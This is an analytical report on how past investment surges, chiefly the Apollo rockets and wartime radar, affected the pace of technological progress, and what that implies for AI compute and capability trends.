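# Investment surges and technology trends: what past spending booms did to the pace of progress, and what they imply for AI

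## What a spending surge can do to a performance trend

An investment surge is a period of several years in which spending on a technology grows much faster than before, ending in a plateau or a fall. Artificial intelligence appears to be in one now, though how it will end is unknown. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Capability has also grown, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from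 2019 to 2025. The question is what happens to capability if spending stops rising.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to the growth rate of the computing power used for research and training, so if the second halves, the first does too. They assume that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development through software alone. Both series grew at roughly constant rates throughout the period they study, so they had no slowdown to observe. The proportionality rests on the model and on a check within two families of language models, which they do not consider decisive. Older technologies do have slowdowns on record, which is why this report examines them.

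### Growth factors and logarithmic scales

Technologies tend to improve by multiplication. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, describe performance as usually exponential in time, with rates that run from 3 to 65% a year depending on the technology. A convenient way to state such a pace is the growth factor, the number by which a measure is multiplied in a year: 1.5 means 50% a year. If performance starts at $Q_0$ and has a constant growth factor $g$, then after $t$ years

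$$Q(t) = Q_0\,g^{t}, \qquad \log Q(t) = \log Q_0 + t\,\log g .$$

People draw these trends on logarithmic scales because of the second form. Equal distances up a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the logarithm of the growth factor $g$. The time to double is $\log 2/\log g$ years.

A linear axis hides changes in the growth rate, which matter most here. Suppose a technology has been doubling every year and then starts growing by only 50% a year. The yearly additions soon start increasing again, so the curve still rises ever more steeply on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the line becomes visibly less steep when growth slows.

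### Scale and efficiency

A scale metric measures the performance of the largest or best system, such as the height of the tallest building in a city. It can rise just because somebody spends more money on one object. An efficiency metric measures performance per dollar, per joule or per unit, such as the distance a car travels on a litre of fuel. Buying a thousand more cars doesn't change it. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) gives the general form of an efficiency metric as output divided by a constraint, which need not be money.

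The choice of constraint often makes little difference. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) draws on 71 performance measures in 28 fields and finds similar yearly rates of improvement whether performance is divided by dollars or by something like volume. (Piston engines, in watts per dollar, improved by about 7% a year from 1896 to 1971.) One enormous exception appears in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which reports on a search by AI Impacts, a research group, for abrupt jumps in 38 technological trends. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half as effective as TNT, by weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as effective. But they did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar, although the cost estimates are very uncertain.

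In the same collection, trends in the size of some object had more than five abrupt departures each, compared with an average of about two. This is roughly what one would expect, because a single determined builder can push size up.

For a scale metric there is an identity which does much of the work in what follows. Let $P$ be the performance of the largest system, $S$ the spending on it and $E$ the performance that a dollar buys. Then

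$$P = S \times E, \qquad g_P = g_S \times g_E .$$

The growth factors multiply, and their logarithms add.

Suppose spending on the largest system in a technology triples every year while performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold. The performance of the largest system then grows 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold a year and doubles about every 6 months. If spending levels off after four years, performance grows only 1.4-fold a year and doubles about every 25 months, even though engineers are improving performance per dollar as fast as before.

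The level, however, stays higher for as long as spending holds at the plateau. Four years of tripling have multiplied the budget by 3⁴ = 81, so the system remains 81 times larger than efficiency alone would have made it. If the budget instead drops back to where it began, that advantage disappears.

| Years from start | Efficiency alone | Surge, then plateau | Surge, then return to the old budget |
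|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 311 | 311 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 610 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 1,195 | 14.8 |

The last column shows the largest system that the current budget can pay for. An old machine may keep running for a while after the money stops, and past records are never erased, so a chart of all-time records can still show high performance long after anyone could afford to repeat it.

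Slower growth in spending is enough to reduce the pace. If spending grew 1.5 times a year instead of 3, the combined factor would be 2.1 and the doubling time about 11 months, nearly twice as long as before. Logarithms also give a fair way to divide the credit. In the example, log 3 is 77% of log 4.2, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the pace.

Measured growth rates fit the identity only approximately, because researchers rarely have figures for every component of every system. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year, which multiplies to 2.6. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into chip speed (1.41), number of chips (1.69) and length of training (1.53),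 the product was about 3.6, but compute measured directly had grown 4.17 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data; for the models with complete data, the product grew 4.27 times a year. Discrepancies of this size are ordinary between separately fitted trends and shouldn't be the basis for a theory.

A scale metric is more misleading when it resembles an efficiency metric. Performance per chip is an example, because it leaves out the price of the chip, which can rise. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip launched in 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. Performance per dollar also depends on what the seller charges. A rush of buyers can push up prices and hide a real technical gain, while a glut can lower prices and make a technology that has barely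 improved seem to have advanced.

The weak point of the worked example is that it holds efficiency growth at 1.4 whatever happens to spending. The identity is true by the definition of $E$, so it leaves open whether $S$ affects $E$. There are good reasons to think it often does. Spending pays for research and also for production, and under Wright's law unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows in proportion when the computing power available for experiments grows more slowly. If something like that holds generally, 1.4 is too high for efficiency growth after a surge. So a slowdown in the largest system is close to guaranteed after spending levels off, and we learn little from it, but what happens to performance per dollar is an open question each time.

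### Four outcomes

Judging what a surge did requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Statisticians who evaluate health policies call this the counterfactual. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) describes it as the old trend, continued unchanged past the date of the intervention. The four outcomes below differ in where the performance curve ends up relative to this continued trend on a logarithmic axis.

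In a reversion, performance rises above the old trend, then falls back to it when the spending ends. Grace's collection includes a stark example in the time needed to send a short message across the Atlantic. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut this from over a week by ship to hours, but it failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later. The immediate cause of the reversion was the cable's failure rather than a budget cut, although lack of support apparently caused most of the delay that followed.

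A level shift is a lasting gain, after which the trend resumes its old pace. The curve rises steeply during the surge, then runs parallel to the old trend line and above it. The plateau column in the table follows this pattern.

Pull-forward is progress that arrives earlier because of a surge, followed by slower progress until the old trend line catches up. A surge can cause this by using up the easy improvements or by getting customers to buy next year's equipment now. Performance doesn't fall, so pull-forward is easy to confuse with a level shift until the old trend line reaches the curve, which can take a long time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived, based on the previous rate. By the same conversion, an 81-fold lead at 1.4 times a year is 13 years, which is how long the old trend would take to draw level if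 the largest system in the example stayed exactly as it was.

An estimate of how many years a jump in performance puts a technology ahead of its old trend is only as reliable as the estimate of that trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures no one built a larger one for some forty years. Grace estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But their growth may have been closer to hyperbolic, in which case the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

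A rate change is a lasting change in the pace of the trend, so the gap between the new curve and the old trend line keeps widening. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by around half a percent a year before the 1940s. Over the following 65 years, as lasers replaced flashes of excited argon, it grew by an average of 90% a year. For forecasts decades ahead, a rate change matters far more than a level shift of any plausible size, because the widening gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple.

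Reversion and pull-forward look the same if you measure only the distance from the old trend, because in both a lead appears and later vanishes. But in a reversion people lose something they had, while in a pull-forward they keep it and would have had it by then on the old trend anyway. Health statisticians have names for most of these shapes. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, distinguish a step ("also called a level shift"), a pulse that returns to baseline, and a ramp, which is a change of slope. They also give an example in which bad publicity about statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, caused both a temporary rise in the number of patients who stopped taking them and a sustained fall in the amount pharmacies dispensed. A spending surge can also produce two shapes at once,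 with a reversion in the largest system and a level shift in performance per dollar.

The effect on the trend depends heavily on how the surge ends. If spending plateaus, the identity implies that the scale metric stays high and at least appears to have shifted to a new level, even if engineers learned nothing from the spending. But someone has to pay again each time the system needs replacing. If spending falls, the scale metric falls in proportion unless efficiency gains make up the difference. In the example, halving the budget would reduce the 81-fold lead to about 40-fold.

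How a surge ends affects efficiency less directly. Engineers do not forget a better process overnight when spending falls, so a gain in performance per dollar has a decent chance of surviving the fall, at least while a working industry remains to use the process. A fall can still slow further improvement, because there are fewer research projects and fewer units produced. A plateau keeps laboratories and factories running, so it is more favorable to a lasting change in the rate of improvement, though we cannot tell from the identity whether it is enough.

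While a surge is still running, the curve fits all four outcomes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers considered whether training models to act as agents over many steps was a one-time boost from easy gains, after which growth in the time horizon would slow, or the start of a faster trend. They thought the faster trend was more likely. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats technology costs as a random walk with drift, which amounts to assuming level shifts, because every shock changes the level permanently and the old pace continues from there. This is a sensible default for forecasting, but most of the historical series are too short for statistical tests to confirm it.

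### How the cases were chosen

The evidence comes from eight technologies: the Apollo programme's rockets, wartime radar, wartime aircraft, optical fiber, semiconductors, government supercomputers, DNA sequencing and Bitcoin mining chips. Each improved faster while spending on it rose steeply, and the spending later levelled off or fell. They are not a random sample of surges, because a technology had to improve faster during its surge to be included. Surges that achieved little also tend to be forgotten, or at least not cited by people who want another one.

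Stine (2009) gives an example of this pattern in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress. Policymakers who wanted a concentrated push on energy research cited the atomic bomb and the Moon landing as models. The United States had already tried such a push after the two energy crises of the 1970s, and observers have generally judged it less successful than either project. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges a similar problem with its own collection. Its researchers looked for abrupt jumps, so the set is "heavily skewed" toward large ones, and Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a large jump as an upper bound.

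The eight cases therefore cannot show how often a surge of spending speeds up a technology's progress. They are better suited to showing what happened to the gains, where there were any, once spending stopped growing. Even then, the sample probably favors technologies that turned out well, because those still in use have longer and better records than those that were abandoned.

It is also hard to tell how much of the progress the spending caused, because money goes to technologies that already look promising, and a discovery can prompt both the spending and the progress. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but it came soon after physicists discovered nuclear fission, and no budget would have made a chemical explosive that powerful.

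## Apollo and heavy-lift rockets

Apollo was the United States programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. President Kennedy asked Congress for it in May 1961, when NASA, the civilian space agency, was less than three years old and no American had yet orbited the Earth. About two thirds of the money went into the spacecraft and the Saturn rockets that launched them. The rockets are the better test of how a spending surge affects progress, because people have kept launching things into orbit ever since, leaving a long record to study.

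### The budget

Apollo cost $25.8 billion in the money of the time, according to Casey Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, which rebuilt the figures year by year from NASA's budget documents to Congress. A version later appeared in the journal *Space Policy*. Dreier's total is within 2% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported in 1973. The often-quoted figure of about $20 billion leaves out launch sites, test stands, tracking stations and overhead. Dreier's total is equivalent to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Dreier estimates that the programme would have needed $641 billion to take up the same share of the economy in 2019.

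The NASA columns below come from the series behind The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*, which uses a price index that NASA designed for aerospace projects. The last column shows Dreier's yearly amounts adjusted with the same index. Its sum is about 2% above the published total, so the decimals are only approximate.

| Fiscal year | NASA, billions of 2025 dollars | NASA's share of federal spending | Apollo, billions of 2025 dollars |
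|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8.3 | 0.43% | 0.9 |
| 1961 | 14.9 | 0.76% | 4.6 |
| 1962 | 27.1 | 1.18% | 13.1 |
| 1963 | 52.8 | 2.29% | 28.7 |
| 1964 | 70.1 | 3.52% | 43.6 |
| 1965 | 69.8 | 4.31% | 42.5 |
| 1966 | 64.9 | 4.41% | 41.8 |
| 1967 | 59.4 | 3.45% | 40.3 |
| 1968 | 52.0 | 2.65% | 34.1 |
| 1969 | 42.9 | 2.31% | 26.3 |
| 1970 | 37.6 | 1.92% | 19.4 |
| 1971 | 31.3 | 1.61% | 10.5 |
| 1972 | 29.6 | 1.48% | 6.9 |
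| 1973 | 28.8 | 1.35% | 1.5 |

Apollo's spending rose more than ninefold between 1961 and 1964, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and then stayed above $40 billion for four years. Spending peaked in 1964 in constant dollars and in 1967 in the dollars of the time, while NASA's share of the federal budget peaked in 1966. That share is uncertain, since American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3% for 1965, a full percentage point higher than the table. Apollo's funding later fell almost as fast as it had risen. NASA's total budget fell by nearly 60% between 1964 and 1973 and has never since been much more than half its 1964 level.

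Obligations for the Saturn rockets peaked at $1.54 billion in fiscal 1966, in the dollars of the time. By fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first Moon landing, they had fallen 63% to $578 million, and construction of facilities had dropped to nothing. This pattern is usual for a large development project, where the expensive work comes before the flights, but it means the United States was already running down its heavy-lift industry when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon.

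### Payload to orbit

The natural measure of a rocket's scale is the payload it can lift to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, was launched in January 1958 and weighed 14 kg. Saturn I, which the army's rocket team had begun before Apollo existed, could lift about 9 tonnes when it first reached orbit in January 1964. The Saturn V, which first flew in November 1967, could eventually lift about 140 tonnes. The American record therefore grew roughly ten-thousandfold in a decade, and it doubled about once a year from Saturn I to Saturn V.

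Nothing since has matched it.

| Rocket | First flight | Rated payload to low orbit, tonnes | Heaviest load so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1967 | 140, counting the third stage and its fuel | Skylab space station, 77 tonnes |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | 27.5 | Chandra telescope and its booster stage, 23 tonnes |
| Energia (Soviet Union) | 1987 | 100 | Buran shuttle, about 80 tonnes |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | 64, if no booster returns | A communications satellite of about 9 tonnes, to a higher orbit |
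| Space Launch System (SLS) | 2022 | 95 | Orion capsule, about 26 tonnes, toward the Moon |
| Starship | 2023 | 100 or more (planned) | 26 satellites, 44 to 52 tonnes |

The two columns of weights differ a lot, which is a reason for caution with any chart of the "largest rocket". Falcon Heavy has never carried anything close to its rating. The Saturn V's 140 tonnes includes a partly fuelled rocket stage that the Moon missions needed to leave Earth orbit. The heaviest thing it delivered for use in orbit was Skylab.

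SpaceX's Starship is the first serious challenger to the Saturn V. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 communications satellites. *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (Space.com, 2026) gives their mass as roughly 2,000 kg each, which makes the load 52 tonnes, while a flight-by-flight tally lists 44 tonnes. A second orbital flight in November carried the same number of satellites. SpaceX plans to carry about 60 at a time, or some 120 tonnes, but Starship's demonstrated payload is about a third of the Saturn V's rating and well short of Skylab's mass. The comparison is arguably unfair because the Saturn V figure includes a rocket stage and the Starship figure does not. Starship's upper stage weighs well over 100 tonnes empty, so Starship has probably passed the Saturn V in total mass placed in orbit, though not in payload.

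After the final Saturn V put Skylab into orbit in May 1973, American heavy-lift capacity fell back to about where it would have been without the Moon program, an unusually complete reversion. That baseline is hard to estimate because rockets had only a few years of history before the surge. The US Air Force's Titan rockets offer a rough guide, because the military paid for them separately and for its own reasons. The Titan IIIC of 1965 lifted about 13 tonnes and the last version, in the 1990s, about 22, growth of less than 2% a year. The Shuttle's 27.5 tonnes is not far from that trend.

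Payload also fell by more than the budget cut would imply. NASA's budget in 1973 was 41% of its 1964 level. If payload scaled with spending, as in the identity for scale metrics, the agency could have kept a rocket in the 57-tonne class. But a big rocket needs a whole factory, test stands and launch crews, so below some level of funding an agency can't keep one at all.

### Launch cost per kilogram

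Cost per kilogram to orbit, the efficiency metric, followed a very different pattern. The first satellites were extremely expensive by weight because the rockets were tiny and each carried only a few kilograms. Costs fell steeply in the 1960s as rockets grew. They then changed little from 1970 to 2000, averaging about $18,500 per kilogram, according to *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) by Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center.

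The Saturn V's ranking on cost per kilogram depends on whether one counts development. The Planetary Society puts total spending on the rocket at $80 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $44,000 per kilogram when spread over its thirteen flights at 140 tonnes each. A commonly quoted figure for one more launch around 1970 is $185 million. Adjusted with NASA's inflation index, that is roughly $1.9 billion, or $13,000 per kilogram. Once development was paid for, an additional Saturn V was therefore rather good value compared with later launch vehicles.

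The Shuttle came next, which NASA had promoted as a cheap, reusable replacement. Jones estimates that it cost about $1.5 billion per flight, or $54,500 per kilogram. *Costs of US piloted programs*, in The Space Review, separately puts the whole Shuttle programme at about $200 billion in 2010 dollars, which also works out to about $1.5 billion for each of its 135 flights.

The big fall in launch costs came after 2010, with SpaceX's Falcon 9. Jones divides the advertised price of $62 million by a maximum payload of 22.8 tonnes and gets $2,720 per kilogram, a seventh of the earlier average and a twentieth of the Shuttle's cost. That figure is a little low, because the rocket can carry its maximum payload only if the booster is discarded, while the advertised price assumes that SpaceX recovers it. With a more recent price of about $70 million and the 17.5 tonnes or so that the rocket can carry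 when the booster returns, the figure is nearer $4,000, still far below the earlier average. Both figures are based on prices, and SpaceX's own cost per flight is probably a good deal lower.

SpaceX reported spending about $300 million on developing the first Falcon 9, very little by Apollo's standards. NASA later used its cost model to estimate $1.7 to $4 billion for the same job. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, and reusing boosters has since helped lower costs further, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. In November 2026 SpaceX also recovered a Starship upper stage, catching it with the arms of the launch tower, although it lost the booster on that flight. Starship has no demonstrated cost per kilogram yet, because one catch is not enough to establish what it will cost to inspect, repair and fly the stage again.

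The cost of reaching orbit fell rapidly for a decade, then barely fell for some forty years. Pull-forward fits this pattern best, but the fit is weak. The pre-surge trend is too short to extrapolate, and much of the early saving came from rockets that the military had developed as ballistic missiles, which would have existed without Apollo. Whether or not pull-forward is the right label, there is no sign of a rate change, since costs fell no faster after the largest burst of spending in the history of rocketry than before it.

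### How the Saturn V disappeared

In August 1968, four months before the Saturn V first carried a crew, NASA administrator James Webb limited production to the fifteen rockets already on order. In 1970 the agency cancelled three planned Moon landings, and parts of the leftover rockets are now museum exhibits.

By then, Congress had turned down most of what a Saturn V might have carried next. For fiscal 1968, NASA requested $455 million for Apollo Applications, a plan to use Apollo hardware for other missions, and received $316 million. It also requested $71.5 million for Voyager, a pair of Mars landers (unrelated to the later probes) that were to travel on a Saturn V, and received nothing. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space station, a Moon base, a reusable shuttle and a mission to Mars. The White House approved a reduced version of the shuttle. Apollo was meant to beat the Soviet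 Union, and once it had, few politicians saw a reason to keep paying. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA reported that it had accomplished Apollo's objectives and needed no money for the program for 1974.

No other buyer for the Saturn V was in sight. Communications and military satellites weighed a few tonnes at most, so smaller rockets could launch them. A manufacturer with several customers can lose one and keep producing at a lower rate, but the Saturn V had only one customer, which needed it for a single purpose.

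The industry then dispersed. At its height, NASA had more than 34,000 employees and another 375,000 people working for its contractors. The factory near New Orleans that had built the first stage switched to making fuel tanks for the Shuttle. NASA kept the blueprints on microfilm, despite a persistent story that it lost them, but they didn't fully show how the rocket was built. When NASA engineers took apart an old F-1, the engine that powered the first stage, they found that workers had built each one largely by hand, with adjustments that nobody had written down. The engineers had to scan the parts to learn how the engine fit together, as Lee Hutchinson described for Ars Technica in 2013. The country's spending had partly bought production experience, which was lost when the workers left.

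### Was the problem only a lack of demand?

Perhaps engineers could have built another Saturn V at any time, and heavy lift stagnated because nobody wanted it. If so, we can learn little about technological progress from this case, just as we can't conclude that people forgot how to build pyramids just because they stopped building them.

This objection is a strong one. Energia worked on both of its flights, although the first payload was lost because of its own guidance error. The Soviet Union then dissolved, and no one had a payload for the rocket. Falcon Heavy has been available since 2018 at a far lower price than anything comparable, but it accounts for only 14 of the Falcon family's 720 launches to late November 2026. Customers have recently wanted a lot of mass in orbit, but in small pieces. Falcon rockets carried about 1,200 tonnes in 2023 alone, nearly all of it in loads an eighth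 the size of a Saturn V's. All thirteen Saturn Vs together could have lifted at most 1,820 tonnes.

Building a heavy-lift rocket was also technically hard. The Soviet Union wanted a Moon rocket badly enough to build the N1, but it failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. SLS had a committed customer and reused the Shuttle's engines, but it still took from 2010, when Congress ordered it, until 2022 to fly. Money explains some of that delay. Dreier compared SLS as of 2019 with the Saturn V at the same age and found that the Saturn V had received $60 billion, with the money arriving early, while SLS had received $17.5 billion in flat yearly amounts. The delay therefore does not prove that engineers had forgotten how to build such a rocket, but it does show that a country that wanted one had to pay for most of the development again.

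Demand also depends on price. At $18,500 per kilogram, only governments and telecommunications companies could afford to send payloads to orbit. SpaceX became its own largest customer once launches were cheap enough to make a network of thousands of satellites worth building, and it is developing Starship partly to enlarge that network. On balance, the objection seems right that the immediate constraint on heavy lift from 1973 until quite recently was a shortage of payloads more than a shortage of engineers. But payloads were scarce partly because the spending surge had produced large rockets without making launches cheap.

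The heavy-lift capability lapsed. A technological gain that depends on one buyer's continued interest can be lost even if every engineer remembers how it works.

### What outlasted the programme

Some of what Apollo paid for is still in use. Dreier counts $1.8 billion, in dollars of the time, spent on building facilities, which now serve other rockets. Falcon Heavy flies from the pad that launched Apollo 11, and SpaceX plans to launch Starship from the same complex. The fuel injector in Falcon 9's engines follows a design that engineers at TRW developed for the lunar lander. Sadeh, who studied Apollo's effects on society, concluded that the direct effects are mostly within the space programme itself, in how NASA plans and manages projects, with a few specific cases outside it.

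Critics think Apollo's legacy was mixed even within the space programme. The New Atlantis' *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (2016) argues that the Moon landing convinced the American space establishment that a large government crash programme was the best or only way to do anything significant, and that decades of human spaceflight run this way had produced "precious little". At the time, the United States relied on Russia to take its astronauts to the space station. SpaceX's capsules have since ended that dependence, which lends some support to the critics' case against the crash-programme model.

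The strongest candidate for a lasting effect outside rocketry is the integrated circuit, a chip that holds several transistors on one piece of silicon. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed Apollo's guidance computer around these chips in 1962, when they had been on the market for only about a year. The first version used about 4,100 chips, and the version that flew to the Moon used about 2,800, each more complex. Eldon Hall, who led the hardware design, gives the widely repeated figure that Apollo was using 60% of American production in 1963 (*Journey to the Moon*, 1996).

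John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives the value of American output and the average price for each year. Dividing one by the other implies that manufacturers sold about half a million circuits in 1963. Sixty percent of those would have filled more than 70 guidance computers, far more than had been built by then. Either the 60 percent share describes only a few months, or many of the chips went into testing and spares.

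Tilton's prices show how fast the market changed:

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Share bought for defense and space |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Chip prices fell about 40% a year while the government's share of purchases dropped by nearly two thirds. Apollo bought chips early, when they were unreliable and few others would buy them, and the testing it required made them better. The air force was also buying chips for the Minuteman II missile, which accounted for 20% of all sales in 1965, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022). Commercial buyers took over so quickly that the industry would very likely have appeared without the Moon landing, and Apollo seems to have brought it forward by a few years. The gain lasted after NASA stopped buying, because by then most customers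 were commercial companies.

The best evidence on the wider economy comes from Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's *Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth* (2025), which found that NASA's research spending increased manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries, both locally and nationally. NASA chose contractors in areas with strong industries that might have grown anyway, so comparing places that received a lot of NASA money with places that received little would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley therefore used the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which sent money to places that already specialised in the relevant technologies, for reasons unrelated to how those places were doing.

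In the places and industries that received the money, a dollar spent on reaching the Moon seems to have raised growth about as much as economists find for a dollar of other government spending. That is well short of what the space programme's supporters had claimed. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute estimated a return of 33% a year on civilian space research, apparently by assuming that such research paid off as well as American research in general. Kantor and Whalley's estimates cover manufacturing, so they could miss benefits that spread through better computers or through industries with no NASA contracts.

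## Wartime radar and microwave electronics

The United States stopped launching heavy rockets soon after Apollo's funding ran out. Funding for wartime radar research ended even faster, at the end of 1945, but engineers kept improving the electronics it had paid for.

### A strong pulse at a short wavelength

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from something 15 km away. The pulse spreads out on the way there and the echo on the way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance. Doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power.

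A radar's wavelength, $\lambda$, limits how narrow its beam can be. An antenna of diameter $D$ produces a beam roughly $\lambda/D$ radians wide. At 10 cm, a dish 1.8 metres across gives a beam of three or four degrees, narrow enough to help aim an anti-aircraft gun. At 1.5 metres, a common wavelength for British and American sets in 1940, the same beam would take a dish 27 metres across, too large for a night fighter to carry.

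Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States understood this before the war, but nobody had a transmitter powerful enough at such short wavelengths. The US Army tried microwaves in the 1930s, detected ships at about 900 metres, and gave up in 1936. Early in 1940 the best American microwave tube, the klystron, produced roughly one watt at 10 cm.

### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

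John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a far stronger microwave source, the cavity magnetron, in February 1940. It was a vacuum tube built into a copper block, with a ring of holes around a central chamber. A magnet bends the paths of electrons leaving a hot electrode in the centre, so they circle past the holes and set up electrical oscillations in them, much as blowing across the mouth of a bottle makes the air inside hum. The size of the holes determines the wavelength, and the solid copper carries off heat.

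Britain had little industrial capacity to spare for the magnetron, so in September 1940 a delegation, the Tizard Mission, took one to the United States along with other military secrets, hoping for American help with production. Bell Telephone Laboratories tested it and measured an output of about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 cm. Within weeks, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to host a new radar laboratory. Its founders called it the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it did nuclear physics.

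The laboratory started with a contract for $455,000 and had about 30 physicists by mid-December 1940. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later defense research centre that took over some of its people and methods, the wartime laboratory peaked in 1945 at 3,500 employees and close to $4 million a month. Another count gives nearly 3,900 employees that August. Its staff therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, and its monthly spending reached almost nine times the original contract. It designed more than 100 radar systems, and manufacturers built about $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs. It closed on 31 December 1945, and most of the scientists went back to their universities.

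| Date | Source of the microwaves | Peak power | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1940 | Best American klystron | about 1 W, continuous | 10 cm |
| February 1940 | Randall and Boot's first magnetron | about 400 W | 9.8 cm |
| Autumn 1940 | British magnetron tested at Bell | about 15 kW | 10 cm |
| 1941 | Type 271 naval radar, early version | 5 kW | 10 cm |
| 1944 | SCR-720 night-fighter radar | 70 kW | 9 cm |
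| 1944 | SCR-584 gun-aiming radar | 250 kW | 10 cm |
| 1945 | Most powerful magnetrons | around 1,000 kW | 10 cm |

On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the increase in power from the klystron to the SCR-584 came before the Radiation Laboratory opened. As with the atomic bomb, American money therefore followed the breakthrough rather than producing it. From the Bell test to the SCR-584's first use in combat early in 1944, power grew about 17-fold, or roughly 2.3-fold a year. A radar's range grows with the fourth root of its power, so that increase alone would only double the range.

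Much of the laboratory's work does not show up in peak power, though. Its engineers worked on antennas, receivers, displays and automatic tracking, and moved to shorter wavelengths. The H2X radar, which let American bombers find targets through cloud, worked at 3 cm.

### Did the pace hold?

Peak power is also a poor measure over long periods, because a tube can produce an enormous pulse if it is then off for long enough. Engineers who compare microwave tubes across decades prefer average power multiplied by the square of the frequency, $Pf^2$. The frequency is squared because a tube's working parts shrink with the wavelength. Doubling the frequency roughly halves their width and height, leaving a quarter of the area to carry the electron beam and get rid of heat. By this measure, a tube that delivers the same power at twice the frequency is four times as good. Buying more tubes doesn't raise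 $Pf^2$, so it is closer to an efficiency metric than a rocket's payload is, although it leaves out price.

Qiu, Levush and colleagues (2009) chart each type of tube separately from 1930 to 2010 and describe the progress as steady. $Pf^2$ for one important type, the helix travelling-wave tube, rose about a thousandfold in fifty years, which is 15% a year, or a doubling every five years.

Wartime records are too sparse to fit a growth rate, but the specifications of two radars allow a rough comparison. Average power is peak power times pulse length times pulses per second, which gives about 4 watts for the early Type 271 and 340 watts for the SCR-584. Multiplying by the square of the frequency in gigahertz gives roughly 33 and 3,100 watt-GHz². That is a more than ninetyfold increase in about three years, although the two sets did different jobs and either may have run its tube below its limit.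 Two such points can't establish a trend, but they suggest that wartime growth was many times faster than 15% a year.

The emergency pace almost certainly did not last. Qiu and colleagues list a 400-watt, 95 GHz klystron whose $Pf^2$ is about 1,200 times that of the SCR-584. The two are 65 years apart, so $Pf^2$ grew by an average of 11 or 12% a year. Both postwar figures fall within the range that Basnet and Magee found for technologies in general.

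There is no good way to tell whether this was faster or slower than the pace before the surge, because useful power at 10 cm hardly existed before 1940 and so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The later record also comes largely from people with a stake in the technology. Qiu and his co-authors worked mostly for military laboratories and companies that make tubes. *Vacuum electronics at the dawn of the twenty-first century* (Granatstein, Parker and Armstrong, 1999) calls the improvements of the previous quarter century substantial. *Radio-Frequency (RF) Vacuum Electronics* (Parker and Abrams, 1987) had described the field as resurgent, which suggests that it had been through a lull, or at least that people thought so.

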